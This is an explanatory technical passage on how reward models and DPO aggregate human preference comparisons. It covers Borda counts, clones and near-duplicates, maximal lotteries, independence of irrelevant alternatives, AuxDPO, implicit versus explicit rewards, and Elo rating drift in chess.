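The average win rate, or Borda count, can also be read as a percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if each rater has a consistent ranking, a response's Borda count is the share of the pool that a rater places below it, averaged over raters. It can therefore change when other responses are added to the pool, just as a student's class rank can change when other students join the class.

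A test of the theorem used synthetic responses numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued a response below 0.8 at its number, but above 0.8, half of them valued it at twice its number and the other half at zero. Each response's average value is therefore its number, so the response at 1 is the best. But half of the raters put that response in the bottom fifth of the pool, so its average win rate is only 55 percent, while a response just below 0.8 wins about 90 percent of the time. The learned scores closely followed the win rates rather than the average values.

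The two orders do agree if each response's value varies among raters independently and in the same way, apart from some unusual distributions. Without such an assumption, no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. Procaccia and colleagues prove this with pairs of populations like these. In one, every rater values B 0.69 more than A. In the other, half the raters value B 6.91 more than A, and half value it 0.69 less. B wins two-thirds of comparisons in both, so any method must return the same scores for both, even though the average gap is 0.69 in the first and 3.11 in the second.

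Hidden context is easy to find in real preference data. In HH-RLHF, half of the comparisons come from raters who judged helpfulness and half from raters who judged harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the response accounted for 89 percent of the variation in value when they trained on helpfulness data, 77 percent when they trained on harmlessness data, and 53 percent when they trained on both.

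They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 percent of the prompts, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25 percent for the one trained on both. A response's score therefore depends on the mix of raters and instructions behind the labels, as well as on the comparison pool. This experiment varied the labels and the pool together, so it doesn't isolate their separate effects.

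### Adding green to red and blue

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show the effect of the response pool when the raters stay the same. Of five people choosing a favorite color, two prefer red to green and green to blue, and the other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

If red and blue are the only options, blue wins 3 to 2. When green is added, red gets 2 wins against blue and 5 against green, for a total of 7. Blue gets 3 against red and 3 against green, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red is now first, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

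In a Bradley–Terry fit without a penalty, blue scores 0.41 (70 Elo points) above red in the first pool. If raters compare all three colors equally often, red scores 0.31 (53 Elo points) above blue. The second fit predicts that red would beat blue 58 percent of the time, but red wins only 40 percent.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this reversal with Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model. For each of 2,048 comparisons, they drew two colors and one of the five people at random and recorded that person's choice. They trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used it to train a policy to answer a prompt asking for its favorite color. The policy almost always answered blue when the data included two colors and red when it included three.

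The experiment shows that the reversal also occurs in real training, not just in the idealized theorem. But unlike ordinary preference data, the experiment uses single-word responses and simulated people with fixed rankings, so every pair appears in hundreds of comparisons.

Red is also a defensible winner here, because every person ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Blue is the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. A majority vote shows which of two options more people prefer, whereas a Borda count measures how high people rank an option within a given list.

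Whoever chooses which responses are compared has some influence over the scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand the aggregation rule could influence a reward model through the comparisons they provide and how they label them.

### Near-duplicate responses

A pool of responses can also change by including the same answer several times in slightly different words. Voting theorists call such options clones, and a voting rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of one candidate never changes whether another candidate wins.

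Procaccia and colleagues adapted this requirement to reward models. They place each response at a point in space, for example using an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A method is robust to near-duplicates if, for any pool and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one moves no existing score by more than δ and gives the new response a score within δ of its neighbor's. The definition assumes that the data contain every pair and match the true preference probabilities, so it leaves out sampling noise.

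They proved that the standard fit with a penalty on squared scores fails this test. The proof uses the three groups of raters described earlier and adds an exact copy of C. Before the copy is added, A has an average win rate of 54 percent against the other responses and B has 50 percent. C usually beats A and usually loses to B, so a second C lowers A's average to 51 percent and raises B's to 55 percent, which puts B first. The copy is at distance zero from C, so the method fails for every choice of ε.

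The change in scores is modest: by the least-squares approximation, ignoring the penalty, A goes from about 22 Elo points above B to about 17 below. The copy shifts the gaps between scores because it changes how often each pair is compared. These frequencies matter here only because the raters' combined preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

Developers can find and merge exact copies before training. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that responses expressing the same answer with slight differences are harder to deal with, and that language models naturally produce many of them. In a pool drawn from a policy, an answer that accounts for 30 percent of the draws has the same influence whether it comes in one wording or fifty. Its influence grows if the next policy produces it more often.

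Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on text with a single prompt, "Describe Paris." They had GPT-4o-mini write descriptions that focused on romance, art or food, and had the same model play three types of raters. Forty percent of the simulated raters really liked romance, were mildly interested in art and were very uninterested in food. Another 30 percent ranked food first, then romance, then art, and the last 30 percent ranked art first, then food, then romance. These are the rankings from the proof, with romance as A, art as B and food as C.

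The researchers made two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. For the first, they drew topics at random from romance, art and food. For the second, they added "restaurants" to the list, which raised the share of descriptions about food from a third to about a half. They trained small neural networks on embeddings of the descriptions. Descriptions of romance had the highest average score with the first dataset, while descriptions of art had the highest with the second.

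Unlike in the theorem, each response in this study was compared only once, as in most real datasets, and the reward network still carried the effect across similar texts. However, the researchers chose a population in which duplicates were known to cause trouble. They say that the study does not show how common duplicates are in practice, that an ordinary request to describe Paris might not produce such sharply divided topics, and that the effect depends on the raters' preferences. With one prompt and simulated raters, the study shows that duplicates can change which topic scores highest, but not how often this happens.

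### Weighting responses by the space they represent

Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that have close neighbors. The developer chooses a space meant to contain all possible responses. Each response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Training multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

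Their illustration places responses at three corners of a unit square. The responses at (0, 0) and (1, 1) each get a weight of 0.375, and the one between them at (1, 0) gets 0.25. They then add a near-duplicate of the (1, 1) response at (0.9, 1).

| Response | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

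The added response takes most of its neighbor's weight because it is closer to the rest of the square. Together the two have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the neighbor alone before, so the other two responses lose only a little. As the near-duplicates get closer together, the change in the others' weights shrinks to zero.

The resulting scores rank responses by a weighted average win rate. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the scores are robust to near-duplicates if each rater's values change smoothly from one response to nearby ones. In the Paris study, the weighted scores for the three topics were roughly the same with and without the restaurant descriptions.

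The method weights the loss to approximate what it would be if the pool contained every response in the space, not just those that happened to be collected. The scores therefore still depend on what the developer counts as a possible response and how the developer measures distance. The Paris study mainly used a cube in the embedding space, and other choices gave similar results. But most points in the cube may not correspond to any text a person would write, and an odd response in an otherwise empty region can get a large weight.

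The theory also assumes that every pair of responses is compared many times. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as one option, but the scores could then depend on how the developer draws the clusters. The method protects only against near-duplicates, so a new response that is far from all the others can still change their scores.

### Replacing scores with a lottery

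Another remedy is to use a maximal lottery instead of scoring each response. The margin of one response over another is the share of raters who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. A maximal lottery picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no other way of choosing, random or not, has a positive average margin over it. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always picks it. In the color example, the lottery always picks blue, whether or not green is included.

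The three groups of raters produce a cycle, so the lottery has to spread probability across all three responses. A beats B by 28 percentage points, B beats C by 28, and C beats A by 10. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A and C about 42 percent each and B about 15 percent. Adding a copy of C leaves the probabilities of A and B unchanged, and the two copies can split C's probability in any proportion.

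A language model has too many possible responses to list all the margins, so Munos and colleagues approximate the same solution by training. They first train a preference model on pairs of responses. The policy and an opponent then each generate a response, and the policy's reward is the preference model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response wins. In their main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery, assuming that raters with no preference choose at random.

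They also trained a policy of this type on their color data. It answered blue almost every time, whether there were two colors or three. When they gave it a population of three people whose preferences formed a perfect cycle, it chose each color about a third of the time. The policy trained on reward-model scores settled on a single color, which happened to be green.

The lottery can also be less sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. Munos and colleagues describe three types of raters, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses, and whose preferences together form a cycle. A policy that simply maximizes reward always picks the first response if the types make up 32, 34 and 34 percent of raters, but always picks the second if they make up 34, 33 and 33 percent. With the same change in raters, the lottery's probabilities of choosing the three responses move only from 34,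 34 and 32 percent to 33, 33 and 34 percent.

However, that smoothness is not guaranteed. With only two responses, a lottery gives all the probability to the one with more support, even if that support is only 51 percent. In the color example, the two people who rank blue last get blue every time.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is limited. When Munos and colleagues had a large language model judge summaries, it preferred those from one of their policies 60 percent of the time over those from a policy trained with a reward model. They caution that the two methods depended on different learned models and that they had not tuned the settings for each, so the result doesn't establish that either method is better.

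The probabilities in a lottery also can't replace the missing scores, because a good response that loses narrowly to a Condorcet winner gets a probability of zero, just as a terrible one does.

### What in a lottery still depends on the pool

The ideal lottery depends on which distinct responses are available, but not on how often raters compared each pair or how many copies of a response exist. If A and B were the only options in the example above, A would get all the probability. Adding C cuts A to 42.5 percent and gives B 15 percent, even though raters' preferences between A and B don't change.

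A preference model is more accurate for the kinds of responses it was trained on, so Munos and colleagues also penalize moving away from a reference policy, which may be the one that wrote the training responses. The solution therefore depends on the reference policy, so two developers with the same preference model but different reference policies would generally reach different equilibria.

Even so, Munos and colleagues argue that when a new policy changes the pool of responses, developers have to relearn a reward model but could keep a preference model and add new data to it. They did not test this over successive rounds of training.

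### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The color example seems to violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But researchers use this name for two different principles and criticize reward models both for assuming IIA and for violating it.

Under the first version, from R. Duncan Luce, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options from a menu stays the same whatever else is on the menu. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that this is unrealistic for text. Suppose people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat" as their favorite pet. If "feline" joins the menu, Luce's principle allows "dog" to fall to one third, with "cat" and "feline" also at one third. In reality, dog lovers would still choose "dog," and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline."

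Training on such menus can reward the less popular answer. Suppose 60 percent of raters like one kind of answer and 40 percent like another, and each menu has two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The two more popular answers are each chosen 30 percent of the time, and the less popular one is chosen 40 percent of the time. A model that assumes Luce's principle then scores the less popular answer 0.29 higher than each of the others. If each menu has only one answer of each kind, the model correctly scores the more popular answer 0.41 higher.

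Xu and colleagues found the same problem in a trained reward model. They compared short GPT-3.5 answers with more informative GPT-4 answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of answers matched the raters' choices on about 70 percent of test pairs. When the model was instead trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it matched fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

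For reward models and DPO, these failures require menus of at least three responses, and most preference data consist of pairs. The researchers suggest converting a choice from a longer menu into several pairs, but warn that this may have its own flaws. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the others, would not fix their example. The GPT-3.5 answer would get three wins over GPT-4 answers whenever a rater chose it, but only one loss whenever a rater didn't. With a 30 percent chance of being chosen, it would still win 56 percent of its comparisons. Asking raters to judge separate pairs avoids this problem.

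Some other training methods fail even with pairs, because they use the log of a response's probability as its score. Xu and colleagues consider a case where 60 percent of raters prefer an idea that the policy can express in 10 ways to one that it can express in $n$ ways. A policy that matches the preferences for individual responses expresses the popular idea with probability $15/(15+n)$, which is 60 percent when $n$ is 10 and 13 percent when $n$ is 100. Long answers can be reworded in more ways than short ones, so these methods would tend to favor long answers.

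Under the second version of IIA, from the economist Kenneth Arrow, a group's ranking of A and B should depend only on how its members rank A against B. The Borda count violates this principle, and so does a Bradley–Terry fit to pairs when raters disagree, as in the red and blue example. A reward model can therefore assume Luce's principle and still violate Arrow's.

Violating Arrow's principle is not necessarily a mistake. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) argues that how A and B do against other candidates is relevant to ranking them against each other. It endorses a weaker rule: changing a result that involves neither A nor B must not turn a win for A into a win for B. Ranking by average win rate satisfies this rule, because a result between C and D doesn't affect the win rate of A or B. In the color example, including green shows that two people put blue last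 and nobody puts red last, which a vote between only red and blue couldn't show.

This defense is much weaker for near-duplicates, because a second copy of an answer reveals almost nothing new about the raters. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) points out that a clone-independent rule would also prevent the failures that Xu and colleagues attribute to IIA. With such a rule, a developer could let distinct alternatives, but not copies, influence the ranking.

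The defense also works best when someone has chosen the alternatives for a reason. An election has an official list of candidates, all included because they might win, but a reward model's pool usually contains whatever responses an earlier policy happened to generate.

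## Why implicit rewards are more exposed to the choice of pairs

Disagreement among raters is one source of misfit, but the implicit rewards of a language model trained with DPO can misfit even when every comparison follows the Bradley–Terry model, with one true score per response. These rewards are computed from the language model's own probabilities, so the only possible sets of rewards are those that some setting of its parameters can produce.

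Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO on the assumption that the policy could give any probability to any response. A real network computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so making one polite refusal more likely usually makes similar refusals more likely too, whether or not raters like them.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what DPO learns under this restriction. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of implicit rewards that the network can produce, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ the number of times raters compare responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$. Their Proposition 1 states that, apart from sampling noise, DPO's implicit reward is

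$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,D\bigl(\sigma(r^*(x,y)-r^*(x,y'))\,\|\,\sigma(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))\bigr),$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the weighted projection described earlier, except that the scores are no longer free. If the network can produce the true reward gaps, the comparison frequencies don't matter. Otherwise the network must get some pairs wrong, and which ones depends on the frequencies.

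The set $\mathcal{R}$ is generally a curved surface. To analyze it, Gopalan and colleagues replace it with the flat surface that touches it at the reference model:

$$r(x,y) \approx \beta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

Here $\theta-\theta_0$ is the change in the parameters, and the gradient measures how each parameter affects the log-probability of $y$. The approximation is accurate when β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model. Developers usually choose much smaller values, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) puts the common range at 0.03 to 0.1. The projection result holds for any β, but conclusions from the flat surface may not.

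### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it produces each response a third of the time. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely.

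Apart from a constant that all three share, the implicit rewards are $(a, -a, 0)$, where $a = \beta\theta$. This form is exact, so the rewards in this example don't rely on the flat-surface approximation. No value of $a$ reproduces all the true gaps.

If raters compare only responses 1 and 3, response 1 should be ahead by 1, so DPO sets $a$ to 1. If they compare only responses 1 and 2, response 2 should be ahead by 1, which gives $a = -0.5$. If they compare only responses 2 and 3, response 2 should be ahead by 2, which gives $a = -2$. The table adds two pools that contain every pair.

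| Comparisons | $a$ | Rewards of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | – | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Only 1–3 | 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Only 1–2 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Only 2–3 | −2 | −2, 2, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 1–3 ten times as often as each other pair | 0.40 | 0.40, −0.40, 0 | 1, 3, 2 |

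The gap between responses 1 and 2 ranges from 347 Elo points in favor of response 1 to 695 in favor of response 2. No pool produces the true order, because a score of the form $(a, -a, 0)$ cannot put response 3 alone in last place.

The policy can also get worse. When β is 10 and the comparisons include only responses 1 and 3, the probability of the best response falls from 33 to 30 percent, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.97.

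The reversal also happens in the last pool in the table, where every pair is compared, so missing comparisons don't explain it. If raters compare responses 1 and 2 as often as responses 2 and 3, DPO puts response 1 above response 2 whenever raters compare responses 1 and 3 more than about 3.6 times as often as either of those pairs. At that threshold, DPO leaves the policy unchanged.

A reward model with a separate score for each response would recover the scores 1, 2 and 0 from any pool of pairs that links all three responses. If raters compared only responses 1 and 3, such a model would have no basis for scoring response 2. DPO gives response 2 a score of −1 anyway, because in this policy the rewards of responses 1 and 2 must sum to zero.

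Scarce data can cause similar errors without any misfit. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a test with three responses in which the policy that supplies the data produces the best one 93 percent of the time and the other two 4 and 3 percent of the time. If both responses in a pair come from that policy, only 0.24 percent of pairs compare the two rare ones. DPO then estimates their rewards poorly and may overestimate one of them. More comparisons of the rare responses would fix this, whereas in the example from Gopalan and colleagues, more data only makes the estimate of the wrong $a$ more precise.

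### AuxDPO

Two-stage training, in which developers train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning to raise the policy's reward, would do better in the three-response example. Suppose the reward model has learned the true rewards. A small θ adds θ/3 to the probability of response 1 and takes θ/3 from response 2, so the average reward changes by −θ/3. The penalty for moving away from the reference model is about βθ²/3. Reward minus penalty is highest at βθ = −0.5, or $a = -0.5$.

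Gopalan and colleagues designed AuxDPO, a variant of DPO, to reach this solution regardless of the comparison frequencies. It adds a trainable offset to the implicit reward of each training response. The offsets must not change which policy is best, at least for small changes to the policy. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore have the same offset, $c$, because an equal bonus for both gives no reason to change θ.

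With response 3's offset at zero, the scores become $(a+c, -a+c, 0)$. They match the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 when $a = -0.5$ and $c = 1.5$. Because the fit is now exact, any pool that links all three responses gives the same answer. The researchers prove that AuxDPO also reaches the two-stage solution for general policies, up to an error that shrinks as β grows.

The tests of AuxDPO used language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then given multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It answered 25.4 percent correctly before this training, 27.1 percent after DPO and 39.3 percent after AuxDPO. When it was trained on other questions from the same benchmark instead, it answered 46.6 percent correctly after DPO and 52.0 percent after AuxDPO.

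Another test measured how often the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 14 percent with DPO and 32 percent with AuxDPO, relative to the original model. For a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, DPO lowered accuracy by 8 percent and AuxDPO raised it by 18 percent.

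AuxDPO was clearly the better training method in these tests, but the researchers didn't vary the pairs used for training, so the results don't show that its rewards depend less on the choice of pairs. Comparing probabilities also doesn't test implicit rewards, which are measured relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes the chosen response 1 percent of the time and the rejected one 50 percent. If β is 0.1 and the chosen response's reward is 0.2 higher, the ideal policy's implicit rewards rank the pair correctly, but it still writes the rejected response almost 7 times as often as the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats such cases as violations of a hidden assumption in DPO's derivation, that the best policy gives the preferred response the higher probability.

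It is also unclear how much of AuxDPO's advantage comes from correcting misfit. Gopalan and colleagues note that a language model typically has far more parameters than there are training pairs. Unless the gradients of some responses were combinations of the others, such a model could fit every training comparison on the flat surface without offsets, and only offsets of zero would exactly meet the researchers' condition. For large models, the researchers enforce the condition only approximately, one batch at a time, and keep the offsets from shrinking to zero.

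They did find that AuxDPO had a large advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, which should make misfit more severe. When the whole network is trained, the restriction on implicit rewards may affect the scores of all other responses more than it affects the fit to the training pairs.

### The ratio of chosen to rejected responses

Pan and colleagues analyze DPO without assuming that a true reward exists. They suppose that chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected responses come independently from a distribution $\pi_l$, the same condition that makes the Bradley–Terry model fit exactly. If the policy can represent any probabilities, the best DPO policy satisfies

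$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Under that condition, the implicit reward is therefore the same log ratio as the Bradley–Terry score, apart from a constant for each prompt. Like that score, it changes when developers replace the source of the chosen or rejected responses.

A small β greatly magnifies the effect on the policy. If β is 0.1 and a response is three times as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, DPO multiplies its weight by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. If a new source of rejected responses makes that response half as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones, DPO divides its weight by 1,024.

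Real training is much less sensitive to the choice of pairs, at least in the quality of the policy's answers. For 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, Pan and colleagues used a separate reward model to sort responses into five quality levels: best, high, medium, low and worst. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on different combinations of these levels and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, an automated judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

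The win rate was 36.5 percent when the best responses were the chosen ones and the worst were the rejected ones. Replacing the rejected responses with high-quality ones lowered the win rate by 2.9 points, to 33.6 percent. Replacing the chosen responses with low-quality ones instead lowered it by 10.7 points, to 25.8 percent.

Pan and colleagues explain that two sources of rejected responses can lead to similar policies if they differ mainly on responses that are rare among the chosen ones, because DPO makes those responses unlikely in either case. The implicit rewards for those responses could still differ a great deal, and the difference would not show up in win rates because the policies seldom generate them. The experiment is reassuring for developers who only want a good policy, but less so for those who want to score other responses with its implicit rewards.

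### Scoring new prompts and new responses

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which have a separate output for the score. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, starting from Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on pairs from five others.

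The explicit model was more accurate in 52 percent of the experiments on held-out pairs from the training dataset and in over 90 percent of those on other datasets. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit rewards' accuracy was 3 percent lower on average, and 7 percent lower at most, across five settings with shifted data.

Changing datasets changes both the prompts and the responses, so the researchers also tested each change separately with Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. To change the responses, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but tested on answers from two versions of Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 labeling the pairs. The implicit rewards did worse in both tests.

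A developer faces response shift when using an old reward to score a new policy's answers. Lin and colleagues also tested this in training, by repeatedly generating new responses, labeling them with one of the two kinds of reward and training the policy on the results. Both versions started with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1 percent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After two rounds, the rate was 13.9 percent with explicit rewards and 11.1 percent with implicit ones.

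### Reliance on particular words

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace much of the gap to how the two kinds of reward respond to wording. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network produces for the whole text. If training leaves the representations fixed, a small step on a pair changes the score of another response $y$ in proportion to

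$$h(y)\cdot\bigl(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\bigr),$$

where $h$ is the representation of the prompt and response together. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of its paraphrases.

An implicit reward depends on the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Training that makes "agree" more likely at some point in an answer may make "concur" less likely, even though the two mean the same. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for implicit rewards in which the coefficient is positive wherever two responses share a token. Where the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Training that raises the reward of a response can therefore lower the reward of its paraphrase.

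They prove an extreme case of this for one-token responses. With fixed representations, DPO adjusts only the output weights of tokens that appear in the training pairs. The gap between the implicit rewards of any two tokens outside those pairs stays at zero, so the implicit reward model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if their representations are informative.

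To test this on sentences, the researchers asked language models whether they agreed with various statements. They wrote eight responses, marking the four that expressed agreement as chosen and the four that expressed disagreement as rejected. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models ranked only about 2 percent of pairs correctly. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so training had pushed the rewards of the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

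The differences were smaller on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect math solutions. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
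| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards therefore don't always generalize worse. After training on chat, they were 10 points more accurate on math and code. Reliance on particular words doesn't explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause open. Their results differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found the two kinds of reward about equally accurate on held-out pairs.

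Razin and colleagues found evidence against another proposed explanation for the gap, that a DPO model must learn to write good responses while an explicit model only has to recognize them. They tested it with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model could not generate a single correct route, yet it distinguished correct from incorrect routes 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model.

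A more recent but less controlled comparison also favors explicit models. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit rewards of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model averaged 55.4, while four explicit models of similar size averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. These models differ in their training data and the language models they started from, so the gap may not come from the type of reward.

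These tests of generalization all change the responses that a trained model scores, whereas experiments that reweight a reward model's data change how often each pair appears in training. If implicit rewards depend more on wording, rewording the training responses should change those rewards more, but neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues tested this.

### Limits of explicit reward models

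An explicit reward model is also a network with a limited set of possible scores, so the projection argument applies to it. If its scores had to take the form $(a, -a, 0)$, it would make the same errors as DPO in the three-response example.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage training, assuming unlimited data and pairs drawn from the reference model. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward gaps, the two methods produce equally good policies, even when neither model can express the true rewards. If only the reward model can express the true rewards, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the policy can, DPO has the advantage.

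They confirmed both kinds of advantage using a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. Two-stage training did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers and used an accurate reward model. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. Developers have sometimes used reward models far smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues cite a case where the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion, so the explicit rewards could well have been more restricted than the implicit ones.

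The claim that implicit rewards are more exposed therefore depends on how hard each network's task is. A language model writes one token at a time, so DPO has to adjust the probability of a first word according to how good the likely continuations are. Suppose β is 1 and, after "Yes", the reference model is equally likely to write an ending worth 1 or an ending worth 0. Shi and colleagues' formula gives "Yes" a value of $\log(0.5e + 0.5)$, or 0.62. If the reference model wrote the better ending 90 percent of the time, the value would be 0.93. An explicit model only has to learn the values of the complete responses, which are 1 and 0 regardless of the reference model.

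This extra complexity can also make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, an explicit model's squared error can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. For 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO's error would be about 14 times as large, ignoring constants. Razin and colleagues object that the result depends on an unusual reward model and an estimation method tailored to the task. But Shi and colleagues also found that ordinary explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit ones when trained on a few thousand real preference pairs.

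Two-stage training also limits how the comparison frequencies can affect the policy. These frequencies influence the reward model, but the reinforcement learning that follows weights responses by how often the policy generates them, not by how often raters compared them. If the reward model is accurate, this stage cannot lower the policy's average true reward below the reference model's, whereas DPO did in the three-response example. This guarantee does not hold for an inaccurate reward model, whose errors may also depend on the pool.

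## What chess and other games show about rating pools

FIDE, the international chess federation, has used Elo ratings since 1970. Its first list had 555 players and its July 2026 list had about 560,000, according to Howard's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* (2026). The pool has kept changing as players joined, improved and retired. Computers can also judge the quality of chess moves without relying on game results, and reward-model data usually lack a comparable independent measure.

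### How points move through a pool

When two players have the same step size, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser loses, so games between them don't change the total number of points in the pool.

Suppose three established players have ratings of 1900, and a junior who is just as strong joins with a rating of 1500. FIDE's table gives a 400-point favorite an expected score of 92 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Since the players are equally strong, each established player averages 50 percent against the junior. With a step size of 20, the established player loses an average of 20 × (0.92 − 0.50) = 8.4 points in the first game. Ghita's *Why chess ratings don't mean what they used to* gives the same figure for a draw between two such players.

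The four ratings add up to 7,200. If the four keep playing one another, their ratings settle around 1800. Each established player has then lost 100 points without playing any worse and is now underrated too. At other tournaments, the established players take points from opponents who have never met the junior.

FIDE reduces this effect by giving juniors a step size of 40, so the junior gains two points for every point an opponent loses. All four ratings in the example would then settle around 1843. But juniors mostly play other juniors, who also have a step size of 40, and these games add no points to the pool even if both players are improving. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), the statistician and FIDE consultant Jeff Sonas expects this to be the main weakness of the current rules.

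Players also affect the pool's ratings when they leave. If every player's rating updates with the same step size, a player who enters at 1200, improves and retires at 1900 takes 700 points out of the pool.

Players who often meet underrated newcomers lose rating points first, while the elite, who mostly play one another, lose them last. This changes the gaps between players, so subtracting one rating from another doesn't remove the effect, as it would if everyone's rating fell by the same amount.

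Ratings in an isolated pool can drift far from players' real strength. In 1997, Claude Bloodgood reached second place on the US Chess Federation's list with a rating of 2789. Bloodgood was in prison and had organized many events with a small group of low-rated prisoners. Howard reports that a writer who looked at the games put Bloodgood's real strength at no more than 2300.

### The dispute over inflation

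Rating inflation means that the same rating represents less skill over time, and deflation is the reverse. In chess, only Bobby Fischer and Anatoly Karpov had ratings above 2700 in the early 1970s, whereas the July 2026 list has 35 such players. The increase may be due to inflation, or there may be more very strong players now. Game results can't show which, because today's players can't play the Fischer of 1972.

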